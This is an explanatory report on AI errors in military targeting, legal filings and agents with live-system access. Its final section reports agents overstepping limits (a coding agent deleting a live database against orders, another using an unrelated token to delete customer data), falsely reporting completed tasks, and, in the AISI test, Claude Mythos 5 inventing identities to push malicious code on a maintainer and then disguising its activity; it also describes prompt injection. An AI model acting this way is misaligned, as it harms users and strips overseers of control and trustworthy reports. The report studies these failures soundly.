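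Most of these commitments concern the decision to use nuclear weapons, and an AI system that only produces warnings or lists of options could comply with them. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the US made a broader commitment to keep a human in the loop for actions critical to informing or carrying out the president's decision. But it didn't require that person to have evidence independent of the machine, such as the radar data that Petrov could check.

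## AI-assisted targeting in real wars

Most nuclear powers have promised to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons, but armies already use AI to help choose conventional targets. The best-known system is Maven, which the US military uses to find possible targets and list them for attack. According to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the civilian-casualty monitor Airwars, Google was the system's first technology partner but left in 2018 after protests, and the data-analysis company Palantir replaced it.

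### From raw data to a proposed target

In outline, an attack planned with Maven goes through six steps:

1. The system gathers drone video, satellite images, radar tracks and written reports.
2. Image-recognition models look for objects such as trucks or rocket launchers.
3. The software puts these detections on one screen with what the military already has on file, such as a database entry that labels a building as a barracks.
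4. It proposes targets.
5. Analysts and lawyers check what each target is and whether civilians are nearby.
6. A commander approves the strike.

The software does most of the work in the first four steps, and people are supposed to do the last two.

Former military leaders say in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that AI mostly helps to find unknown or moving targets. A fixed site, such as a known base in Iran, would already be on a list that US Central Command, the headquarters for operations in the Middle East, has compiled over decades. Targeting such a site depends far more on the accuracy of its file than on image recognition.

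In Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times, Maven's image recognition identified about 60% of objects correctly, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30%. Newer models are probably better. A single accuracy figure also doesn't distinguish between overlooking a rocket launcher, which means the army loses a target, and mistaking a tractor for a launcher, which may lead the army to kill a farmer.

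Even a correct detection can lead to a wrongful attack, because detecting a vehicle doesn't show who is in it. In 2019, during the US raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle near the Syrian village of Barisha that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat, who told the broadcaster NPR that they were farm workers on their way home. The military rejected his claim.

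Checking a target takes time, and reviewers have less time for each one when software proposes targets faster. Suppose a team of reviewers has a total of 100 working hours a day. If the software proposes 50 targets, each gets two hours. If it proposes 1,000, each gets six minutes. In six minutes a reviewer can read the file and look at the photograph in it, but probably can't order a new photograph or find someone who knows the town. The check becomes weaker without anyone deciding to weaken it, even though a human still reviews every target.

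### The strike on the school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission reported 157 dead, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The mission concluded that two US cruise missiles had hit the school, and found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. Airwars (2026), which traced victims by name, counts at least 157 dead and 95 wounded. Iranian officials put the toll at 175 or more.

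The school was less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had once been inside its perimeter. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that a wall separating them appeared between 2013 and 2016, according to Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images. The school also had a website, described in the Reuters article *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* in The Business Standard, so anyone who had looked for public evidence that it was a school could have found it.

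The US government has not formally accepted responsibility. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, testified only that the incident "correlated" with a US attack. But on 11 March The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States at fault, probably because of outdated targeting data. Officials stressed that they did not yet know why nobody had double-checked the data. A US official and a person familiar with the targeting gave the Washington Post a similar account, which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) also published.

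All further details come from anonymous sources. The fullest account is Bloomberg's, from September 2026, which relies on people involved in an internal Pentagon review. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarizes that account, but its headline overstates AI's role, since AI is only one of the causes Bloomberg reports.

According to these officials, military databases still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. An analyst had noticed the changes there in 2019, but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main database. The Pentagon had also cut about 90% of the staff who work on preventing civilian harm. Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm specialist looked at the site before the strike.

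The officials also described heavy reliance on Maven. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and Maven cut staff work on target lists from hours to minutes. Maven's recommended targets for the first day included the school site. The officials said some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much, and some expected it to flag outdated intelligence, which it didn't do in this case.

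CNN's sources gave a somewhat different account in July. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), they said senior officials ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency", even though the targeting platform displayed alerts. If so, the problem was more that people overrode the software than that they trusted it. The two accounts could both be true if the platform displayed alerts that many files were old but didn't flag that this one contradicted recent images. Settling this would require the records of what staff saw on their screens.

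Palantir denies that its software was at fault, and told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". Maven reportedly included Claude, Anthropic's language model, at the time. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (June 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike. If the developer can't find out how the military used its model, it can't learn from any mistakes the model made.

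David Petraeus, a retired general and former head of Central Command, said in October that he believed AI had helped with the targeting but a person had made the decision. Bloomberg's account doesn't contradict his assessment. But that person could have approved the strike without having the time or information to notice the mistake.

In July, senators demanded that the Pentagon release the findings of its investigation into the Iran school strike (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to wait until after the midterm elections on 3 November. The findings were still unpublished on 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026).

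### What kind of failure it was

There are three main possibilities. An AI model may have made an error, for example by misreading an image of the school. The software may have accurately passed on a record that was wrong. Or people may have dropped a check because they thought the machine was doing it.

There is little evidence for the first. None of these accounts describes Maven's image recognition mistaking the school for a military building. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, officials told The New York Times early on that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and called the strike "human error in wartime".

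The second has the most support, because the preliminary inquiry, the Washington Post's sources and Bloomberg's sources all point to outdated records. Armies made this kind of mistake long before they had Maven. In 1999, US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had picked out the wrong building, and the databases that should have revealed the mistake still listed the embassy at its old address.

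The evidence for the third is mixed. Cutting the civilian-harm staff was a political decision that would have removed a safeguard with or without Maven, and leaders ordered a very large assault on the first day. But Maven probably made that pace easier to reach. If Bloomberg's sources are right, some staff also relied on it to catch old intelligence, which its maker, Palantir, says wasn't its job. That would be overtrust even if the software worked as designed.

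Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) combines the second and third explanations. It argues that even if AI didn't create the faulty intelligence, it turned that intelligence into decisions faster and left fewer chances to verify it. This seems the most plausible explanation, though nobody has shown that the strike depended on Maven. The site was probably already on the target list, and staff working more slowly from the same database might also have approved the strike.

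Minab therefore supports the reliability critics' claim that institutions rely on AI systems without enough checking, but not their claim that AI fails unpredictably. Anyone could have predicted that a system fed an old database would repeat what was in it. Better image recognition wouldn't have helped unless someone had also used it to compare the file with recent pictures of the site.

### Using more AI to check the intelligence

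Central Command's response included more AI. Together with Palantir and the Pentagon's Maven office, it made dozens of changes to the Maven system, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian, but it still can't correct the military's main databases. The command also uses more public information and has strengthened its procedures for reviewing planned targets before a strike.

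There is a good case for this, even though it may seem like trusting the machine even more. Software can compare thousands of files with recent images and public maps, which no staff could do by hand in the time available. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, some targeting experts suggest automatically comparing files with services such as Google Maps and having a person review any mismatch. Such a check might well have caught the error in Minab. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* goes further, arguing that the failure was preventable because such systems could already flag old data and prompt people to verify it.

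Whether the new check works depends partly on how many people can investigate its warnings. Suppose a list of 10,000 sites includes 50 that are no longer military and are now schools or clinics. The software correctly flags 45 of them, but also flags 5% of the other 9,950. Staff then have about 540 warnings to investigate, more than nine in ten of them false alarms. A team of ten might get through them in a few weeks, but one person working before a surprise attack could not. The software would also miss five of the schools or clinics, and reviewers might check those files less carefully because it had not flagged them.

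### Early use of Maven in Somalia

One strike can't show whether AI makes targeting better or worse overall. Shabibi tried to find out by comparing Airwars' records for Somalia from the two years before and the two years after the US military introduced Maven there in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the main figures, which can be used to calculate the deaths per strike.

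| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilian deaths, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase came from the larger number of strikes. If strikes had been as deadly on average as before, 153 of them would have killed about 60 civilians. So about 35 of the 54 additional deaths came from more strikes and about 19 from deadlier ones.

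The evidence that strikes became more dangerous for civilians is weak. The last row of the table works out to about nine strikes that killed or hurt civilians before and just over 30 after. With numbers this small, the difference between 1 in 7 and 1 in 5 could easily be due to chance.

Other changes may also explain the rise. In 2017 President Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", and strikes there no longer required near certainty that civilians would be unharmed. Lower-ranking officers could approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. The analysis doesn't include a place where the rules loosened in the same way but Maven was absent, so it can't separate Maven's effect from that of the other changes.

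The counts are uncertain. An archived Airwars page, *US Forces in Somalia*, estimates 91 to 167 civilian deaths from declared or likely US actions over almost 19 years, while the military's count is five. The new analysis counts at least 104 deaths in four of those years, though it may include strikes with weaker evidence of US involvement.

Shabibi doesn't claim that Maven caused the deaths, and acknowledges that AI's role is nearly impossible to establish because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it. The more modest conclusion, that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm in Somalia, is fair, but the data can't rule out that it did. If the looser rules would have doubled the deaths per strike and Maven prevented some of them, the table could look the same.

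The first Maven models, however, were too inaccurate to inspire much confidence. In new terrain and uncertain conditions, they detected objects with less than 30% accuracy, and sometimes less than 10%, according to Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. Those figures may not apply to Somalia, since developers first trained the models on drone footage from there. Colin Carroll, who led the system's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than other American conflicts.

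### Lavender and the Patriot

The reported errors in Israel's Lavender system came from how the system itself classified people. In *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, Yuval Abraham (2024) interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers about the war in Gaza. They said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Staff had manually checked a sample of several hundred and found that about 90% were correct, and the army had then approved wide use of the system's lists.

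If that rate held for all 37,000 people on the list, about 3,700 were there by mistake. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorizing a bombing, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. This check would catch a woman marked by mistake, but not a male police officer, a male aid worker, or a man with the same name as a militant.

The Israeli army denied this account. It said that it doesn't use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must examine each target independently. The officers were anonymous and outsiders can't inspect the system, so neither account has been proven.

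If the officers were right, their superiors knew the approximate error rate and accepted it, so "overtrust" doesn't quite describe what happened. Better information about the system's reliability wouldn't have prevented that decision, because the fault lay in how many wrongful deaths the superiors were willing to allow.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot missile systems running conventional software shot down two friendly aircraft. In March, a Patriot system classified a British Tornado jet as a missile that homes in on radar. The jet's identification signal wasn't working, and the US crew had about a minute to decide. They fired and killed both airmen. In April, another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

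In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that the army had trained operators to trust the software. It also noted that real threats were rare. Patriots engaged nine enemy missiles in a campaign with about 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft. A system that mistook only one flight in 10,000 for a missile would do so about four times in a campaign of that size.

| Case | Where the error began | What the human check was |
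|---|---|---|
| Minab, 2026 | An outdated record, according to officials | Unclear until the Pentagon publishes its findings |
| Lavender, reported in 2024 | A system's judgment about a person, according to officers | About 20 seconds, according to one officer; the army says a full review |
| Tornado, 2003 | Software that classified a jet as a missile | About a minute, with no working identification signal |

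### Whether AI makes targeting more precise

Defenders argue that AI can protect civilians. It can compare more sources than a person can, doesn't get tired or frightened, and may notice a playground that an analyst on a night shift would miss. A Palantir spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war. People also make terrible mistakes without AI, or when they reject correct data from a machine, as the crew of the Vincennes did in 1988.

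The argument is plausible, but precision can mean either that a weapon lands where its user aimed it or that the user aimed at the right thing. Precision in the first sense doesn't protect civilians if the chosen target is a school. The missiles in Minab seem to have been precise in that sense, since Maven had reportedly recommended the site they hit.

There is little public evidence that AI improves the choice of targets. In February 2024, US forces attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. According to Airwars, Central Command's chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, said that Maven's algorithms had helped to identify them. Her statement shows that the military used Maven, but not whether Maven improved the choice of targets. The Iraqi government said the strikes hit civilian sites as well as members of its security forces.

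Even if AI reduces the harm from each strike, it could increase the total harm. If it halves the number of civilians killed per strike but lets an army carry out three times as many strikes, 50% more civilians die. More strikes could also end a war sooner and save lives overall, but accuracy figures for Maven can't test that, because it is a claim about the whole war.

The Pentagon is much better placed than outside researchers to answer the question. It could compare how often strikes planned with and without Maven hit the wrong target, using strikes of the same type under the same rules. Outsiders would at least need to know which strikes used AI, and the military keeps that secret.

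## False citations and other AI errors in the courts

AI errors are much easier to study in court filings than in military operations, where secrecy makes it hard to learn whether AI contributed to a wrongful strike. Lawyers support their arguments by citing earlier rulings, which others can look up. The citation "995 F.2d 348", for example, refers to page 348 in volume 995 of a series of US appeals court decisions. In an example from Liu, Stammbach and Henderson's *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), a chatbot gave that citation for *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas*, but it belongs to *Malcolm v. National Gypsum*.

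The opposing side has a strong reason to check citations, because an invented case embarrasses whoever filed it. Judges often then describe the error in a public ruling. These rulings are unusually clear evidence of overtrust, since someone signed a document without making a check that usually takes minutes.

### What Charlotin's database counts

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, began collecting such rulings in April 2025. The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content* put his total at 129 cases in 12 countries that May. Ochsner's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* put it at 712 by December. Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) put it at 2,334, from dozens of countries, on 23 November 2026.

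Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, plus a few in which AI use was only alleged. Many of the rulings contain a warning but no punishment. The list omits fakes that nobody noticed or that a judge ignored.

Vaquill, a legal-data company, downloaded the list on 12 October and found that 1,492 of its 2,184 cases were American. People representing themselves accounted for 885 of the American cases (59%) and lawyers for 587 (39%). The American share is high partly because US court records are easy to search.

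The errors include misused sources as well as invented cases. In 933 of the 2,203 cases listed when Demir (2026) wrote *Commit or Abstain?*, somebody had cited a real source for a point it didn't support.

The number of new cases may now be falling. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. But Charlotin keeps finding older rulings, so the latest counts will probably rise and part of the decline could disappear. The list had 712 cases in December 2025. By October 2026 it had 939 from before 2026, so he evidently added some of them after 2025 ended.

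### From *Mata v. Avianca* to a judge's own order

The first famous case was *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury claim against an airline. The passenger's lawyers used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six decisions that didn't exist. When the airline and the court questioned the citations, the lawyers stood by them and submitted copies of the rulings, which ChatGPT had also made up. In June 2023 Judge Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He also made them write to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion.

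Penalties have since become much larger in the worst cases. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon case, one side deleted its fake citations but kept the statements of law that relied on them, which the court called a coverup. OPB's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026) reports that one lawyer had to pay $109,700 in sanctions and costs, possibly a record.

Judges' staff have made the same mistake. In July 2025 Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, temporarily blocked a state law that restricts diversity programs in public schools and colleges. Robinson (2026) reports in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties* that the order named 11 plaintiffs who had never been part of the case, quoted phrases that weren't in the law, and cited statements from four people who may not exist.

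Lawyers for the state pointed out errors two days later. Wingate replaced the order with a corrected version and called the inaccuracies "clerical", but the new version still cited a case that didn't exist. He later explained that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, on an early draft that hadn't gone through the usual review.

On 22 October 2026 an appeals court threw out Wingate's later injunction against the law and moved the case to another judge, but imposed no sanction. Its reasons included the AI errors and the majority's view that Wingate had misread Supreme Court precedent. The state can now enforce the law while the case continues, according to Arrington (2026) in *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate*.

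Another federal judge, Julien Neals of New Jersey, withdrew an opinion after litigants found AI errors in it. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use* describes the safeguards both judges then adopted. Neals banned clerks and interns from using AI to draft opinions. Wingate required a second review of every draft, with a printed copy of each cited case attached. Reviewers will catch fake cases this way only if the printouts come from a legal database, because the lawyers in *Mata* had copies of the fake cases too.

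### Whether sanctions slowed the growth

In *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025), the software developer Simon Willison recalled hoping that *Mata* would "inoculate" lawyers against the mistake, and admitted that this hope now looked naive. Vaquill counted 4 American cases involving lawyers in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. Sanctions didn't stop the growth, though it might have been faster without them.

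Large penalties are also rare. Vaquill found a fine or fee award in 158 of the 587 American cases involving lawyers, and the median amount was $3,000. Courts imposed a professional sanction in 116 of the cases. A lawyer who saves several hours on every brief may think a small risk of a $3,000 fine is worth taking.

Some courts punish what lawyers do after the error as much as the error itself. In February 2026 an appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if she had been more forthcoming. In June another fined lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from appearing before it for six months, also mentioning their lack of candor. This approach gives lawyers a good reason to admit errors quickly but less reason to check their filings beforehand.

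If sanctions work, errors by lawyers should fall relative to errors by people representing themselves, who have no licence to lose. Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026) reports that New York judges weren't imposing big fines on them. Liu and colleagues do find that these people's share of the cases has risen every year. But the same thing would happen if more people went to court without a lawyer, and they have. *Pro Se Automation*, a study of about 4.6 million federal civil cases, found that their share of filings rose from a steady 11% or so to 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. (Both figures exclude prisoners.)

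Charlotin mostly credits the recent decline to better AI models and tools, which is plausible, but the evidence on models is mixed. Liu and colleagues asked eight generations of ChatGPT to draft the kinds of document that had got people into trouble, then checked more than 8,000 citations. About 25% of the citations from early models were fake. The rate fell to 1.23% in the best version of GPT-4o, from mid-2024, but rose to 6.57% in GPT-5.1, from late 2025. The researchers tested no newer models, so their results can't show whether the models of 2026 improved.

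Even the lowest rate of fake citations is a problem for anyone who doesn't check them. If errors are independent and the rate is 1.23%, a brief with 20 citations has a 22% chance of containing at least one fake. At a rate of 6.57%, the chance is 74%. Newer models also cite more cases per document, and more obscure ones, which take longer to verify.

### Research tools sold to lawyers

Legal publishers sell AI tools that search a database of real cases before answering, which should prevent most invented citations. Some advertised their tools as free of hallucinations. Varun Magesh and colleagues tested this claim in a 2025 study in the Journal of Empirical Legal Studies. They fixed their method in advance, put about 200 questions to tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, and graded the answers by hand. Some questions contained a false premise, such as that Justice Ginsburg had dissented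 in a case where she had joined the majority.

The tools hallucinated in 17% to 33% of answers, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). GPT-4 without such a database did so in 43%, according to *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025). The definition of hallucination included false statements about the law and real sources that didn't support the answer, so a rate of 33% doesn't mean that a third of the answers cited fake cases.

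Thomson Reuters objected that the first version of the study had tested the wrong product, meant for practical guidance rather than case research. The researchers then tested the company's Westlaw research tool, which had the highest error rate in the study. The company replied that its own tests, based on how customers use the tool, showed about 90% accuracy. Both results could be right, because Magesh's team included questions meant to expose weaknesses. But outsiders can't check the company's figure without seeing its questions and how it graded the answers.

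Those products date from 2024, and more recent tests have covered language models instead of the publishers' tools. Demir's test, from October 2026, used 5,314 passages from US court opinions. Each passage cited a case, and the model had to pick the legal point the case stood for. For 1,670 passages, Demir removed the right answer and added the option "none of these". Six language models picked a wrong answer in 38% to 86% of those passages. They were mostly cheap models on low reasoning settings, so the best models would probably do better. But the result shows how a search tool can go wrong when its database doesn't contain the case a lawyer needs.

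The strongest models make errors that are harder to spot. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, describes a test by the legal AI company Harvey in which these models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily, dropped strong arguments, or relied on rulings that other courts had set aside. A program that looks up citations would miss the first two kinds of error, because every case in the brief could be real and correctly described.

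AI can also check filings, but it raises many false alarms. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from briefs and gave GPT-5 access to a legal database. GPT-5 found 84% of the errors, but only 41% of its warnings were correct. Claude Opus 4.8 found 63%, and 76% of its warnings were correct. About a quarter of the citations in the full set contained errors, far more than in a typical brief, so in normal use a larger share of the warnings would be false.

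### Whether an opponent's checks make law safer

Charlotin doesn't think hallucinations are a major problem. "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered," he told Robert. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* gives an earlier count of about 955 documented hallucinations in roughly 40 million US court cases since January 2023, or one in 42,000.

That ratio is too reassuring, because many of those cases probably never involved AI or a brief with citations. Nobody knows the share of AI-assisted briefs that contain a serious error, which would be the useful figure. AI use has grown. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the 2026 complaints that researchers examined in Santa Clara County, compared with almost none in 2022. The exact share is uncertain because one detector flagged between 10% and 98%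 of the same complaints, depending on its settings.

AI tools may have become safer even as the count of bad briefs rose, if their use grew faster than the risk per brief fell. Courts would still have more bad briefs to deal with.

Fake citations can get through when nobody has a strong reason to check them, as in science. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, audited 111 million references in research papers and estimated that 146,932 of those in 2025 papers were invented. Journals and preprint sites caught only a fraction. A scientific reference is about as easy to look up as a court case, but a paper has no opponent who gains by exposing a fake. Yin's estimate and Charlotin's 2,334 cases are only roughly comparable, because Yin searched for fakes directly while Charlotin counts only those that courts discussed. A similar audit of all court filings would surely find more.

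In Wingate's case, checking by the opposing side worked quickly but only in part, because finding an error does little good until someone with authority corrects it. The state's lawyers noticed errors within two days, and a news site publicly questioned the nonexistent case that same month, but the lawsuit stayed with Wingate for another 15 months.

The check also depends on the opponent. A tenant without a lawyer may not know that chatbots invent cases, and commercial databases can charge up to $100 per search. Sometimes neither side checks properly. Amir (2026), in *Judge kicks lawyers off cases are finding out both were using AI*, reports that a judge removed lawyers from a case after discovering that both sides had used AI to argue it. Prosecutors also make these errors, and their opponents may be poor or in jail. Johnson (2026), in *AI led to mistakes in Nevada County criminal cases*,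 reports that a California appeals court decided in August 2026 to appoint a judge to investigate AI errors in four criminal cases.

Some AI-written evidence contains nothing an opponent can look up. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) describes an assault case in which a police officer gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of a mother's interviews. The officer asked it for a victim statement that would "make a judge or reader weep" and achieve the highest sentence. The Court of Appeal condemned the practice but left the four-year sentence in place. Even if every fact in such a statement is true, the judge can't tell how much of the feeling in it is the victim's own.

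Most legal work never reaches a court. Lawyers also write contracts, wills and letters of advice, and AI errors in these appear in Charlotin's list only if they lead to a dispute and a judge identifies the cause. If a chatbot drafts an invalid clause in a will, nobody may have a reason to examine it until the person who made the will has died and can no longer correct it.

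## AI agents with access to live systems and infrastructure

An AI agent's error can take effect at once, because the agent itself sends the email, moves the money or deletes the file. By contrast, a fake citation in a court filing does no harm until a judge relies on it, and the other side usually has weeks to find it.

### What changes when a model can act

Suppose a theatre cancels its Friday show and asks an agent to refund everyone who bought a ticket. The agent reads customers' emails, looks up their bookings, pays the refunds and sends confirmations. If it misunderstands the request, it pays out money it shouldn't, whereas a chatbot would only produce a bad list that someone at the theatre could correct.

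How much damage an AI agent can do depends on its permissions, meaning what its login allows. If a theatre gives an agent the manager's password, the agent can delete bookings or refund the whole season, even if its job requires neither.

Some of an AI agent's actions are irreversible. A theatre's box office can restore a deleted booking from a backup, but it can't unsend 900 emails wrongly telling people that Saturday's show is cancelled.

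An agent's speed also leaves people less time to catch a mistake. A clerk who picked the wrong Friday might pay 30 refunds in an hour before a puzzled customer phoned, while an agent could pay all 900 before anyone had opened the first email.

The agent also reads text written by strangers. A language model receives its instructions and its reading material as one stream of text, so it can mistake one for the other. A customer could write, in white letters on a white background, that any AI reading the message should reply with the full customer list. Security researchers call this attack prompt injection, and knowing more about ticketing wouldn't protect the agent from it.

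Finally, the agent reports on its own work. If it tells the manager that every refund went through when 40 failed, the manager has no reason to check.

### Deleted databases and an outage at Amazon

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an app with an agent from the coding company Replit. Lemkin had told it to change nothing without permission, but it deleted the live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. It then told him that he couldn't restore the data, but he did. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company would automatically keep test databases separate from live ones.

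Lemkin's order was only more text for the model to interpret. A login without permission to delete live data would have blocked the delete command regardless of how the model interpreted his order.

A worse deletion followed in April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental firms. According to its founder, Jer Crane, a coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 hit a login problem while working in a test environment. The agent found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume that held live customer data at Railway, the company's cloud host. The deletion took nine seconds. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know that it also allowed deletions. The backups were on the same volume, so they were deleted too, and the newest separate copy was three months old. Railway later recovered the data.

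In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, had suffered a 13-hour interruption in December 2025 after engineers let its coding agent, Kiro, make changes. Kiro had reportedly deleted a software environment in order to rebuild it. Amazon blamed user error, saying that an engineer had broader permissions than intended and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It also said the interruption affected only one service, which customers use to track their spending, in one region. Amazon has since required a second person to review access to live systems.

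Amazon is probably right that narrower permissions would have prevented the interruption. But the agent's choice also matters, because an engineer with the same permissions might have been less likely to fix a fault by deleting the whole environment. Amazon could test this by comparing how often its engineers and agents take such steps with the same access.

### Twenty researchers try to break six agents

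Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, looked for failures like these. They set up six agents with OpenClaw, a free program that connects a language model to email, chat, files and a schedule. Four agents ran on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual machine and a human owner, and could run any command and rewrite its own operating instructions. For two weeks, 20 researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them misbehave.

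Agents obeyed people who weren't their owners, revealed private information, ran destructive commands, and got stuck in loops that used up computing resources. They also passed unsafe habits on to each other. One agent was supposed to keep some information confidential but had no tool for deleting emails, so it disabled its whole email program without reliably checking that the information was gone. In several cases, agents reported finishing a task when the state of the machine showed that they hadn't.

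False reports may be the most worrying of these failures, because people who supervise an agent often have little other evidence of what it did. In the harm formula, false reports raise the share of errors that nobody catches.

The study shows that these failures can happen but can't show how often they would in normal use, because the researchers were trying to cause them and needed only one success for a case study. The paper also describes attacks that failed, such as an attempt to get an agent to help fake the sender of an email.

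The agents were also less independent than the paper's title suggests. Scheduled tasks often didn't run, people started most of the actions, and the agents usually asked for detailed instructions even when told to work alone. The results are therefore weak evidence about how agents behave when they run unattended for days.

HFES cites the study in urging Congress to restrict AI in power systems and transport. The study is weak evidence about power stations, where engineers would be unlikely to give a chat assistant unlimited access, but better evidence about people who install such agents at home. The researchers kept their agents on isolated machines, whereas OpenClaw can by default reach every file and password on a personal computer.

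### Agents that trust their tools too much

A company could ask a second AI to check the first one's work, but AI systems can overtrust too. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) tested this on models that audit computer code for security flaws. These models often receive notes from a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it. The researchers gave the models real functions with known flaws, and repaired versions of those functions, with either true or false notes. One false note was that line 12 checked whether a number was negative. The model could have seen by reading line 12 that it only returned an error code.

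A model called deepseek-chat found 75% of the flaws when it was given true notes and 64% when it was given false notes that the code was safe. Liu and Gao repeated the test on seven new models, and for four of them the share of flaws found fell by 13 to 19 percentage points.

False alarms did not do the same damage. When deepseek-chat was given false notes that a repaired function still lacked a check, its accuracy rose from 67% to 79%. The alarm directed the model to the right line, where it found the check, while an assurance gave it no reason to look. If agents treat messages from other tools the same way, a false "backup complete" is more dangerous than a false "backup failed".

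Telling the models to treat assurances as unproven claims seemed to help at first, but the benefit disappeared on new examples. Having the model check each note in a separate step and then showing it which notes were wrong worked better. This recovered 12 points for one model, but the gain for another was about half as large and could have been due to chance.

The study covers only 11 versions of Chinese models, nearly all with reasoning turned off or set to low effort. The models received each function without the rest of the program. Some models weren't misled at all, but one of these, qwen-plus, labelled 77% of functions as vulnerable even with true notes, so its result may reflect a general tendency to label code as vulnerable.

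### Claude Mythos 5 and the software maintainer

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, asked agents to find a protected piece of data in a simulated computer network. To measure the agents' full ability, AISI left internet access on and switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. It didn't tell the agents to leave outsiders alone.

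AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the 17 came from nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs.

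In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project on GitHub. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities, and used these identities to press a maintainer to accept the code. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) quotes it telling a maintainer, "I don't think your warning is fair." After someone publicly challenged the code, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to look harmless.

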